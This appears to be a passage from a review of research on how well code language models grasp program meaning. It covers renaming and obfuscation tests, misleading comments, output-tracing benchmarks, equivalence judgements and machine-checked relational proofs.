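Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, a study of code that its owner has deliberately made hard to read. They asked seven models to translate short programs from four languages into Python, then ran the translations against tests. They protected the programs in five ways, including two kinds of neutral renaming, adding dead code, and removing comments and spacing. Averaged over these methods, GPT-4.1's score fell from 92.9% to 90.0%, while Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. The study's text describes the Qwen3-Coder-30B result as a small loss, but its table shows a gain. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, fell from 71.8% to 59.6%.

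The researchers report separate results for renaming only in Java. The seven models averaged 54.1% on the unprotected programs, 58.2% with names such as `v0` and `v1`, and 56.6% with random strings as names. So neutral renaming did not measurably lower the average score.

Translation may be an easy case, however. A model can often translate line by line without working out any values, and the programs came from HumanEval, whose problems models have probably seen many times. The input could also include the original problem statement, which would show what the program was for even though the names no longer did.

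Wen and colleagues also had each model restore the code to readable form before translating it. Six of the seven models did worse, although this step should have helped if missing names were the main obstacle. Their restorations sometimes introduced errors, such as a loop that stopped one step early. In one of the successful cases, a binary search's variables `low`, `high` and `mid` had been renamed `a`, `b` and `c`. GPT-4.1 first got a loop condition wrong but translated the search correctly after restoring the names, which fits the idea that names help a model keep track of values.

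A model can also repeat a false name for an operation that it describes correctly. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 JavaScript programs with deliberately wrong names, such as `attraction` for a force that pushes objects apart. In readable code, the model corrected the wrong names in every test. When an obfuscation tool had scrambled the control flow and encoded the names, the model decoded the false names and kept them. Yet in 15 of 17 runs on one program, its comments described the operation correctly. Telling it to check each name against the mathematics made no difference in any run, but asking for a fresh implementation mostly or entirely removed the false names. The experiment covered only two programs, and the author scored the comments himself, knowing which names were false. Still, it shows why a false name in a model's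 output is weak evidence that the model misread the code, since someone asked to recover a program might reasonably preserve the names they found in it.

Neutral renaming now seems to do capable models little harm when they translate a short program, and somewhat more when they predict its output. Misleading names have less predictable effects. They hurt the strongest small model that Le, Nguyen and Nguyen tested, which neutral names did not, but in *When Names Disappear* they did less harm than look-alike strings. Robustness also varies widely between models. When Spiess and colleagues altered the *CRUXEval* tests, GPT-5.2 became much less accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy barely changed. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any of these and could well rely less on names, but these experiments did not test them.

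## Do larger models and step-by-step reasoning remove the failures?

Many of the models that did worst in the experiments so far were small or old, and many had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A person who had to state a loop's result at a glance would also make mistakes. The failures may therefore come from small model size or too little written reasoning, and a large model that can trace the program in writing may avoid them.

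### What direct answering costs

Lam and colleagues tested both parts of this defence with *CodeCrash*. Its 1,279 output-prediction questions comprise 800 from *CRUXEval* and 479 from LiveCodeBench. The researchers renamed everything to placeholders, restated conditions in roundabout but equivalent forms, and added code that does nothing. Applied together to `count_above`, the changes look roughly like this:

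```python
Var_2 = 7

def f_1():
    return f_1()

def f(Var_1, Var_2):
    Var_3 = 0
    for Var_4 in Var_1:
        if not (Var_4 <= Var_2):
            Var_3 += 1
        if False:
            Var_3 = 0
    return Var_3
```

The function `f_1` would call itself forever, but nothing calls it. The `Var_2` on the first line is also harmless, because `f` uses its own parameter of that name.

Three further changes add misleading English: comments that misdescribe the code, print statements that do the same, and a plausible but false hint about the result. These are the average losses for 17 models answering directly, in percentage points:

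| Change | *CRUXEval* | LiveCodeBench | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Restated conditions | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Useless code | 8.0 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| All three together | 13.2 | 15.5 | 14.0 |
| Misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 | 13.3 |
| False hint | 7.1 | 17.8 | 11.1 |

Renaming lowered scores only slightly on *CRUXEval*, whose functions are already called `f`, and much more on LiveCodeBench, where the original names are informative. The separate losses from the first three changes add up to 12.7 points, only slightly less than the 14.0 points lost when all three are combined.

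### Larger models, same answers at once

Lam and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, except in the Gemini family. The table shows how the combined rewrite affects two families of open models. The loss in points is calculated from the results for the two sets of questions.

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 7.9 | 22% |
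| Llama 3.1 70B | 51.9% | 9.8 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58.7% | 11.0 | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6% | 15.1 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.4% | 17.5 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 59.9% | 15.2 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58.1% | 13.9 | 24% |

The conclusion holds for the last column, though the 405B Llama model did no better there than one about a sixth of its size. The larger Llama models lost more points than the smaller ones. Scale clearly raised accuracy on both versions of the programs but did much less to narrow the accuracy gap between them.

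Scale helped even less on other tasks. Larger models failed more often in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' test with swapped built-in functions. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark of bug repair under eight rewrites, found that robustness did not track size, though it tested much older models, such as CodeT5, and the example it gives for this finding compares models of different designs. Within the range that researchers can measure, size alone does not remove the failures, but these results don't show what happens at the size of today's leading models, whose makers rarely publish parameter counts.

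### Letting the model write out its steps

Lam and colleagues also asked the same 17 models to work through each program before answering. The average share of correct answers lost to the combined rewrite fell from 24.6% to 14.6%.

Some of that improvement comes from a higher starting score. Writing out steps raised average accuracy on the original programs from about 57% to 78%, so the same loss in points would be a smaller share of the score. The loss in points fell only from 14.0 to about 10.7. Still, the models did better on rewritten programs with steps (about 67%) than on the original programs without steps.

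The average also combines models with very different results. GPT-4o's relative loss fell from 20% to 5%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 22% to 28%. A model that often makes mistakes while tracing gains less from writing out the trace, because the useless code adds steps it can get wrong. The researchers also discarded step-by-step answers longer than 2,000 tokens, which may have penalised the longer rewritten programs.

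Reasoning models did far better. The combined rewrite lowered the scores of o3-mini (at its high-effort setting), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by at most about 1.3 points on either set of questions. All three had scored between 93% and 100% on the originals. They also wrote between 50% and 140% more tokens on average after the rewrite. This is what one would expect if the rewrites made the programs longer to trace and the models had room to do the extra work.

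Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TREAT*, applied the *CodeCrash* changes to other programs, which they had collected from two coding-practice sites. Their results mostly agree:

| Model | Accuracy on originals | Relative change, combined rewrite | Relative change, false hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 99.5% | +0.5% | −0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 100.0% | −1.0% | −1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 98.1% | −1.5% | −5.9% |
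| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 94.7% | −8.6% | −7.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, direct | 85.6% | −7.9% | −3.9% |
| GPT-4.1, direct | 78.8% | −12.8% | −20.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, direct | 56.7% | −23.7% | −17.8% |

The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 208 programs, so each of GPT-5's gains and losses is probably a single program. Claude Sonnet 4 is the exception, because even with reasoning its score fell slightly more under the combined rewrite than its predecessor's did without reasoning. Reasoning therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, but changes to structure and names barely affected most of the reasoning models that Gao and colleagues tested.

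### Is trusting a false comment a failure of semantics?

False hints affected some reasoning models much more. In *CodeCrash*, GPT-4o wrote hints that contradict what the program does, and the researchers checked that they were wrong before inserting them as comments. For `count_above` with the list `[3, 8, 5, 9]` and the limit 5, such a hint might be "returns 3, since the limit itself counts". On LiveCodeBench, these hints lowered o3-mini's score by 20 points at low effort and 28 points at high effort, so more reasoning made the loss larger. At least one high-effort answer reached the 20,000-token limit, but the average was 3,767 tokens. At most 19% of the answers can therefore have reached the limit, which is too few to explain the whole 28-point loss.

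The Python interpreter ignores comments, so adding one preserves the program's behaviour, and by the strict definition the model failed. It is less clear whether the model failed at semantics, because whoever wrote the comment may know the program better than the reader does, and a reader who can't trace code reliably should give the comment some weight.

A small calculation shows how much. Suppose comments are right 90% of the time, and a reader's own answer disagrees with one. If the reader traces correctly with probability t, then, leaving aside cases where both are wrong, the odds that the reader is right are

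t × 0.1 : (1 − t) × 0.9.

GPT-4o was right on about 65% of the LiveCodeBench originals when answering directly. At that accuracy, when a comment contradicts the model's own answer, the odds are about five to one in favour of the comment, so following it is sensible. At 99% accuracy, the odds are eleven to one against the comment. o3-mini at high effort had scored 100% on the originals, so it had very good reason to trust its own trace. Its answers therefore show poor judgement about evidence more than a poor grasp of Python.

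The hints lowered QwQ-32B's score by only one point over the whole LiveCodeBench set, but on four questions the model wrote more than 32,000 tokens. Lam and colleagues examined how this happens. The model first traced the program correctly to the right output, then returned to the hint and redid the work again and again without resolving the conflict between the two. Eventually it produced little but the word "Hmm", which it wrote more than 12,000 times.

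This defence works less well for models that answer directly. The researchers told three of them to ignore comments and anything else that wasn't code, which should have helped if the models were merely choosing to trust the comments. Misleading comments had lowered DeepSeek-V3's direct accuracy on LiveCodeBench from 68% to 40%, and the instruction raised it only to 42%. When the model wrote out its steps, the instruction raised accuracy from 70% to 82%, compared with 92% when there were no comments. So without written steps, the model seems largely unable to ignore the English comments, which is closer to a real weakness in reading code. The researchers did not try the instruction on o3-mini.

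### Right answers from wrong steps

A written explanation also lets a person check how a model reached its answer. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked six models with at most 8 billion parameters to predict the outputs of LiveCodeBench programs and explain their predictions. The researchers then judged whether the explanation behind each correct output was sound.

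| Model | Correct outputs | Share of those with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62% | 13% |
| SemCoder 7B | 48% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 61% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 39% | about 50% |
| GraniteCode 8B | 34% | 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% | 50% |

Whether a model reasons before or after it answers probably matters. In the published examples, Qwen2.5-Coder and SemCoder trace the program before answering, while Llama 3.2 and GraniteCode answer first and then justify the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't have helped produce it. The high rates of flawed reasoning may therefore come from models answering directly and justifying the answer afterwards, which would fit the *CodeCrash* results.

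The judgements also look generous. One program counts the whole numbers in the ranges 1 to 3 and 5 to 8, and the correct answer is 7. Llama 3.2 first answered 8. When the researchers told it this was wrong, it answered 7, but its explanation listed only six numbers, leaving out 3. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this as sound reasoning. In another example, GraniteCode answered True, was told this was wrong, and switched to False, the only other possibility. Its new explanation gave the first letters of "an" and "apple" as "an" instead of "aa", and the researchers counted that as sound too. Four of the six models could try again after a wrong answer, so their accuracy figures also include answers they reached with help.

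The researchers then applied five rewrites: random names such as `eAJMfVcq`, mirrored comparisons, swapped branches, `for` loops turned into `while` loops, and partial unrolling, which moves the last pass or two of a loop to just after it. No rewrite lowered any model's accuracy by more than about 8 points. But the set of programs that a model got right changed a great deal, which the flip rate captures and the drop in accuracy does not. Qwen2.5-Coder scored 62% on LiveCodeBench both before and after renaming, yet it got 83% of the programs right in at least one version. About 21% of the programs were therefore wrong in the original and right after renaming, and a similar number must have gone the other way. The researchers made up to two variants of each program, which gave the model extra chances and may inflate the 83% figure.

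A later version of the study adds larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and reports accuracy drops of up to 70% for the best of them. No other result in this section shows a leading model losing nearly that much. One possible cause is that some rewrites can't be applied to every program. Loop unrolling, for example, requires a loop. If the study counted such cases as failures, even a perfect model would appear to lose much of its accuracy.

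### Why did GPT-5.2 do so badly?

The model that lost the most in Spiess and colleagues' tests was one of the strongest they tested, and this result counts most against the defence. This table adds their other results on rewritten *CRUXEval* programs to the figures from earlier sections. The last column shows the share of functions for which a model was right about every input.

| Model | Original | Structure changed | Names changed | Right on every input |
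|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 95.8% | 98.4% | 97% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 76.4% | 75.8% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 66.1% | 61.7% | 61.3% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% | 12% |

The last two rows are almost a controlled experiment, since the distilled model is Llama 3.1 8B after further training on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. That training raised accuracy on the original programs by 28 points. It made the model only slightly less sensitive to rewriting, with about 7% of correct answers lost under either kind of rewrite, compared with about 9% before.

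Surprisingly, GPT-5 Nano held up better than GPT-5.2, even though it is a smaller and older model. Spiess and colleagues suggest that it may be a compressed version of GPT-5, and that compression may have made it less prone to overfitting. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5.2 was almost certainly answering without reasoning first, while GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro belong to model lines that normally reason by default. The researchers ran the commercial models at their default settings, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* and its page for the model both list the default reasoning effort as "none". The *CRUXEval* prompt also forbids any output besides the answer, so GPT-5.2 could not write out its steps there either.

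If so, a score of 76% is not surprising. Lam and colleagues measured 71% for both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on *CRUXEval* under direct answering, and a newer model should do somewhat better. The surprising score is the 99%. Here are GPT-5.2's results in every condition where the program runs without an error:

| Prompt | Program | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Original | Original | 99% |
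| Standard | Original | New | 80% |
| Standard | Renamed | Original | 76% |
| Standard | Restructured | Original | 76% |
| Mentions types and errors | Original | Original | 76% |
| Mentions types and errors | Original | New | 76% |

New inputs removed most of the advantage too, and with the altered prompt the model did no better on the benchmark's own inputs than on new ones. This strengthens the earlier suspicion that GPT-5.2 had seen the benchmark in training and was partly recalling answers. That can't be confirmed without access to OpenAI's training data, but it is possible because OpenAI gives the model's knowledge cutoff as August 2025, well after *CRUXEval* appeared. Familiarity with the benchmark may not fully explain the results, since under the altered prompt the model also wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right.

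If GPT-5.2's real accuracy at direct answering is about 76%, then renaming and restructuring barely lowered it, and the apparent 23-point drop measures lost recall. The comparison is imperfect because the rewritten programs came with the standard prompt, while the 76% on the originals came from the other prompt. Testing GPT-5.2 on newly written functions, with reasoning on and off, would settle most of the question.

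### How far can a model trace?

The reasoning models in *CodeCrash* scored so close to 100% that the benchmark could hardly measure the limits of their ability. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, a benchmark from October 2026, tests newer models on harder programs. It contains no rewrites, but it compares reasoning settings within the same model. Each of its 400 cases has a program and two inputs, one that produces a short run and one that produces a longer run. Models must also give the values of certain variables partway through a loop in the longer run and just after the loop ends.

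| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
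| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Reasoning helped enormously, but models with reasoning on still often failed on longer runs of programs they had handled correctly on shorter ones. On the Python cases, when the input changed but the program text stayed the same, the four high-reasoning settings went from right to wrong 339 times and from wrong to right 26 times. The longer inputs also changed which branches ran and how large the numbers became, so length may not be the only cause. On 30 inputs to one routine from a network-analysis library, the best setting answered 6 of 120 questions and the others answered none.

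Simpler tests show a similar decline. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave models written arithmetic procedures in which each step could use the results of earlier ones. Average accuracy fell from 63% for 5-step procedures to 20% for 95-step ones. Many of the failed answers skipped steps or had no final result.

However, these errors don't accumulate at a steady rate. If every step had the same chance of going wrong, 63% accuracy over 5 steps would imply 91% per step, and a 95-step procedure would almost never succeed. The actual success rate of 20% means that some models or procedures are far more reliable than the average. Assuming independent errors, as the section on changed answers did for the flattened program, is therefore too pessimistic about long traces when the error rate comes from short ones.

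Even models that write out their steps do worse on unfamiliar programs. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) compared programs written by people with programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random test programs. Every model that averaged at least 45% on the human-written programs scored 13 to 40 points lower on the fuzzer's. These models had at most 32 billion parameters. The fuzzer's programs may be harder to execute, so the drop alone doesn't show that the models rely on familiar-looking code.

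### Does reasoning reveal knowledge or replace it?

Step-by-step reasoning could improve a model's answers in two ways. The model might already have worked out what the program does, and the written steps only bring that information out. Or it might reach an answer only by simulating the program in writing, one operation at a time, instead of guessing from what the code resembles.

The clearest case of a prompt revealing knowledge a model already had involved no step-by-step reasoning. Spiess and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that errors were possible answers but gave it no more opportunity to work out its answer than before, so it must already have been able to recognise most of the errors it then named.

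For ordinary outputs, explicit simulation fits the evidence better than the idea that the model already has the answer and reasoning only reveals it. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave the right values inside a loop only once in 400 tries with reasoning off, but more than half the time with it on. If it already had the answer, it should have been right more often without reasoning. Simulation also explains why reasoning models write more when useless code makes a program longer, and why they fail more on longer runs of the same program. Neither change should matter much if the models already had the answer.

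In Rong and colleagues' `binomialCoefficient` example, one model recognized the function and applied the formula, until a rewrite led it to simulate the code instead. Reasoning models probably mix recognition and simulation. One of the long inputs in the October 2026 benchmark is the string "01" repeated 501 times, and a good solver would notice a pattern after a few characters and work out the total without going through all 1,002. A shortcut like that could help explain why models predict final outputs better than the values of variables along the way. But in that case the values after the loop include two numbers besides the final total, so there is also more to get right.

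A model that hadn't learned what `count += 1` does could not trace a loop containing it, however many steps it could write out. A correct trace therefore shows that the model has learned what the individual operations do. If the same model fails when it has to answer directly, it probably can't combine many operations without writing out the steps. This is a narrower failing than having learned only how code looks, but it matters in tools such as autocomplete, which have to respond too quickly for long reasoning.

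A trace also covers only one input, so even a model that traces without error can miss the difference between the `>` and `>=` versions of `count_above` if that input list doesn't contain the limit.

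## Can models tell equivalent programs from different ones?

In an equivalence test, a model must decide whether two programs behave the same on every permitted input. Tracing both programs on one well-chosen input can show that they differ, but it can't show that they are equivalent.

In an equivalence test, a model sees two programs together and must decide whether they are equivalent. The rewrite tests in earlier sections showed the programs in separate conversations, so a model could get both right without comparing them. An equivalence test can also include pairs that really do differ, so the tester can score both how often the model calls equivalent programs different and how often it calls different programs equivalent. A model that always gives the same verdict would have a perfect flip rate in the rewrite tests, but it scores only 50% on a balanced set of pairs.

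A model that judges by how alike two texts look also leaves a recognisable pattern:

| | Texts nearly the same | Texts very different |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent programs | Right | Wrong |
| Different programs | Wrong | Right |

Few benchmarks fill all four cells, so it matters which pairs each one contains.

### Small edits

*What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) introduced SeqCoBench, a benchmark built by applying over 20 kinds of edit to short Python programs. The edits that preserve behaviour are renaming, adding dead code, swapping operands and converting loops. Most of the edits that change behaviour flip one element, for example by turning `>` into `<` or `True` into `False`. The benchmark also pairs each program with five unrelated ones.

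Each method scored how likely the programs in each test pair were to be equivalent. Average precision measures how well those scores rank the pairs, and is 100% if every equivalent pair ranks above every different one. A random order would score about 42%, the share of equivalent pairs in the test set. BLEU, a simple measure that counts shared word sequences, scored 48.5%, and a similar measure based on characters scored 55.3%. Most of the language models did no better than these measures. CodeLlama-34B scored 46.6%, Llama 2 13B scored 43.3%, and StarCoder2-3B scored 34.1%, which is worse than a random order. The exception was CodeLlama-13B at 70.9%, which is odd given that the larger CodeLlama-34B scored much lower.

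The similarity measures' small lead over chance probably comes from the unrelated pairs. If each of the 341 test programs has five unrelated pairs, these make up about two-thirds of the pairs that behave differently. A method that ranked one-operator edits as most alike, behaviour-preserving rewrites next and unrelated programs last would then score about 47%, close to BLEU's result. The models that scored below this apparently could not reliably spot even unrelated programs.

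Those models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones handle such edits far better. *SCRBench* (Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues, 2026) adapted nine of the SeqCoBench edits and applied them in chains of one to five, with at most one edit per chain changing behaviour. It tested five models on 4,500 program pairs, half of them equivalent. Qwen3-235B judged 99.7% of the pairs correctly and stayed above 99% after five edits. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79% after one edit to 61% after five.

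Writing out the reasoning raised Qwen3-235B's score from 88.0% to 99.6% under otherwise identical instructions. This approach suits programs that differ by a chain of small edits, because the model can check each edit separately, and an edit like a consistent renaming preserves behaviour on every input.

GPT-4.1-nano's results show why errors on equivalent and different pairs need to be reported separately. Its overall accuracy was 55%, which looks like chance, but it was right about 99% of the different pairs and only 12% of the equivalent ones. The prompt had included one worked example, whose answer was "no". Without that example, the model still got only 31% of the equivalent pairs right, so the example explains only part of its tendency to answer "no".

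### Rewrites that a compiler would undo

A compiler translates code into instructions for a processor and often simplifies the code on the way. Constant folding replaces a calculation on fixed values with its result. Copy propagation removes needless copies: `new = count + 1` followed by `count = new` becomes `count = count + 1`. Laneve, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Code Understanding in LLMs*, reversed these steps, adding copies and calculations to 11 small Python programs. They asked seven chatbots whether the altered programs did the same thing as the originals, repeating each prompt ten times.

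They report that the chatbots misjudged about 41% of the equivalent versions when given no context, and 29% when told which two techniques had produced them. The error rates also depended on what else was in the prompt. When it contained only equivalent versions, the chatbots misjudged 38% without context and 29% with it. When it also contained versions with bugs, they wrongly rejected 46% of the equivalent ones without context and 32% with it. They caught about 93% of the buggy versions with or without context.

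The added context partly reveals the answer, since both techniques preserve behaviour by design. But the chatbots accepted hardly any more of the buggy versions when given it, so the context seems to have helped them focus on the relevant parts of the code rather than just made them readier to say "equivalent".

Versions with both kinds of clutter were the hardest, with 49% accuracy, compared with 76% for calculations alone and 69% for copies alone. Laneve and colleagues suggest that Python's treatment of lists was one cause of the difficulty. The statement `b = a` effectively copies a number, but it gives a list a second name, so a change made through one name shows up under the other. A model must distinguish these cases to determine whether a copy is harmless. The study tested the free or standard versions of the chatbots from early 2025, and its 11 programs are too few to show much about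 which kinds of code cause trouble.

### Pairs that look nothing alike

*EquiBench* contains 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 different pairs. An early version tested 17 models, mostly from 2024, and asked for only a yes or no answer.

| Category | How the equivalent pairs arise | Best model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A tool deletes code that can never have an effect | 68.8% (o3-mini) | 47.9% |
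| CUDA, for graphics processors | A compiler arranges the same computation in two ways | 62.3% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52.4% |
| x86-64 processor instructions | A search program finds a faster version and proves it equivalent | 84.5% (o3-mini) | 65.8% |
| Python, different algorithms | Two accepted answers to one contest problem | 84.2% (o3-mini) | 67.3% |
| Python, renamed | A tool renames the variables | 91.5% (DeepSeek-R1) | 76.4% |
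| Python, both | Different algorithms with renamed variables | 83.2% (o3-mini) | 67.0% |

The pairs of programs that behave differently come from similar sources. In C, the tool deletes code that has an effect. The CUDA pairs combine two different computations, the processor pairs combine a program with an attempted speed-up that failed a test, and the contest pairs combine an accepted answer with a rejected one. The contest labels are the least certain, because a contest may accept a wrong program if its tests miss the error.

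The final version, published in November 2025, covers 19 models. The best scores in the two hardest categories are 63.8% and 76.2%, and *EquiBench* concludes that models often rely on similarity of text. The best evidence for this in the early version is that accuracy on the heavily restructured programs was so lopsided:

| Model | CUDA, equivalent | CUDA, different | x86-64, equivalent | x86-64, different |
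|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 27.5% | 90.5% | 69.5% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 28.0% | 94.0% | 57.5% | 99.0% |
| o1-mini | 2.5% | 99.0% | 50.0% | 98.5% |

On the CUDA pairs, o1-mini answered "not equivalent" nearly every time. It may have been judging by appearance, since two versions of the same GPU computation can look very different, as can two unrelated computations. Or it may have been unable to show that the programs agreed on every input, in which case "not equivalent" was a reasonable guess for programs that share little text.

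One small experiment favours the first explanation. o3-mini correctly judged two CUDA programs for multiplying a matrix by a vector to be equivalent. The researchers then made two buggy versions by deleting, in turn, each of the two commands that make parallel threads wait for each other. o3-mini called both versions equivalent to the original, which a cautious model should not have done. When given a hint about the missing commands, it changed both verdicts and correctly explained the bugs, so it evidently had knowledge of what the commands do.

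Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right about only 38.5% of the 400 C pairs, which is too far below the 50% expected from guessing to be bad luck. Some feature of the pairs must have led it towards the wrong answer. The C programs are also long, at 541 lines on average, and this category has a stricter definition of equivalence, which requires the programs to agree at every matching point during execution as well as at the end.

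Asking ordinary models to reason in writing did not help on this benchmark. GPT-4o fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, and DeepSeek-V3 from 65.0% to 63.3%. Written steps greatly improved output prediction in *CodeCrash*, where a correct trace gives the answer. For two differently arranged programs, there may be no trace to follow and no list of small edits to check, so the model has to construct its own argument. Models trained to reason did better, and o3-mini had the highest overall score at 78.0%.

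### Which change made the difference?

A model can judge a pair correctly without finding the real difference between the programs, so Saghatchian and colleagues set two further tasks. In one, the model sees two different programs and a list of the nine possible edits, and must say which edit altered the behaviour. In the other, it must name every edit in a valid order.

In `count_above`, for example, changing `value > limit` to `limit < value` preserves behaviour, but changing it to `value < limit` does not. Both edits replace `>` with `<`. If a chain also renames `count` and converts the loop, the model has several visible changes to consider.

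| Model | Right verdict | Right edit blamed | Whole chain right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 26.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 39.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Mistral-Small-24B gave nearly as many correct verdicts as the two strongest models, but it picked the wrong edit almost half the time. With five edits in the chain, it found the right one in only 35% of cases. GPT-4.1-nano's verdicts were close to useless, yet it identified the edit that changed the program's behaviour more often than Mistral did, so its tendency to answer "no" had hidden some ability.

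The last column is weaker evidence about whether models understand what programs do, because a programmer could know exactly what both programs do and still fail to reconstruct five edits in a valid order. Each edit follows its own detailed rule, such as renaming only the most frequent variable, and the order of the edits can affect the exact resulting text. No model succeeded on more than about 1% of the five-edit chains.

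The labels are also more reliable for programs that differ than for equivalent ones. A failed test proves that two programs differ, but the "equivalent" label is based on edits designed to preserve behaviour and on tests that still pass, which don't prove equivalence.

### A proof about two loops

Naming the guilty edit works only when the programs differ. When they are equivalent, the corresponding demand is for a proof, and Wang and colleagues made that demand in their November 2026 study. Their models had to write relational proofs, which follow two programs side by side and state how their variables correspond. A claim in such a proof has the form

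C ~ D : Φ ⇒ Φ′.

It means that if program pieces C and D start in states related by Φ, then either both run forever or both stop in states related by Φ′. For whole programs, Φ would normally be "the inputs are equal" and Φ′ "the outputs are equal".

Here are two ways to double a whole number `n`, returning 0 if it is negative:

```python
# Program 1
x = 0
while x < n:
    x += 1
result = 2 * x

# Program 2
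y = 0
while y < 2 * n:
    y += 2
result = y
```

The proof depends on a shared invariant, a relation between the two programs that holds every time they reach the top of their loops. In this case, the invariant is that y = 2x and `n` is the same in both programs.

1. At the start, x and y are both 0, so y = 2x.
2. If y = 2x, then x < n exactly when y < 2n. The loops therefore both continue or both stop.
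3. One pass changes x to x + 1 and y to y + 2. Since y + 2 = 2x + 2 = 2(x + 1), the relation still holds.
4. When the loops stop, the results are 2x and y, which are equal.

These steps cover every whole number `n` without anyone having to run either program. Choosing the invariant is the hard part. "y is even" is also true at the top of the second loop, but it doesn't constrain x, so step 2 would fail.

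A gap like that is easy to miss in ordinary prose. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 about two versions of a program that draws a fractal pixel by pixel, and both models correctly called them equivalent. But Opus's explanation included the false claim that x and y always match across the programs at the top of the outer loop. One program resets the variables at the end of each pixel and the other at the start of the next, so between pixels x can be 0 in one and 5 in the other. When Opus had to write a formal proof, it used an invariant with separate cases for the first pixel, the point between pixels and the end of the run, and the proof passed.

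A checked proof provides evidence that a stable answer can't, because a model can give a stable answer without analysing the code closely, but a proof passes only if its details are correct. If `y += 2` became `y += 3`, step 3 would be false and the checker would reject the proof, however familiar the programs looked. The proof's claim also covers untested inputs, and when the proof fails, the checker can identify the faulty step. However, the proof doesn't show how the model produced it, and the model might have followed a template from its training data.

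### Five models write proofs

The researchers invented two small languages so that models couldn't rely entirely on programming habits. ProcLang-Obs replaces the usual operators with unfamiliar symbols (□ for addition, △ for multiplication). ProcLang-Alt uses the same symbols and also reverses conditions, so that a loop repeats while its condition is false. Each language has 100 pairs of programs, and each pair has a counterpart in the other language. The two programs in a typical pair have about 42 statements combined.

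A model could derive a claim from the proof rules or leave it as an explicit assumption. A checker tested the derivation, and a solver searched for counterexamples to the assumptions and to the links between claims. The models also predicted both programs' outputs on one input and, in a separate task, gave a verdict with an informal explanation. The table averages results across the two languages. The last figure for Qwen3.8-27B was calculated from the study's totals.

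| Model | Both outputs right | Right verdict | First proof accepted | Accepted with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 99.5% | 100% | 94% | Over 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.5% | 91% | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 63.5% | 86.5% | 53% | 79.5% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78% | 78.5% | 40.5% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.5% | 97% | 40% | About 49% |

Qwen3.8-27B and Opus predicted outputs about equally well, but with feedback Opus reached almost 100% on the proofs, while Qwen reached only about 50%. Tracing one run and finding a relation that holds in all runs are evidently separate skills. GLM-5.3 showed the opposite pattern to Qwen, ranking last at predicting outputs but third at proofs.

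The feedback covered unreadable text, misapplied rules, false assumptions and broken links between claims. Models could also try to derive claims they had first assumed and revise the whole proof twice. The final score counts the best of up to three proofs, so some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts.

Many first proofs failed for reasons that have little to do with programs. Of the 436 that the checker rejected, 170 were unreadable because they did not follow the required format closely enough. Another 159 contained a faulty step, 61 failed a check on an individual claim, and 46 proved something other than the required result. Of Opus's 200 first responses, 58 contained malformed text and only seven contained a false assumption. Its first-attempt score of 54.5% therefore mostly measures how well it wrote in an unfamiliar format, which is consistent with its near-perfect score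 after feedback.

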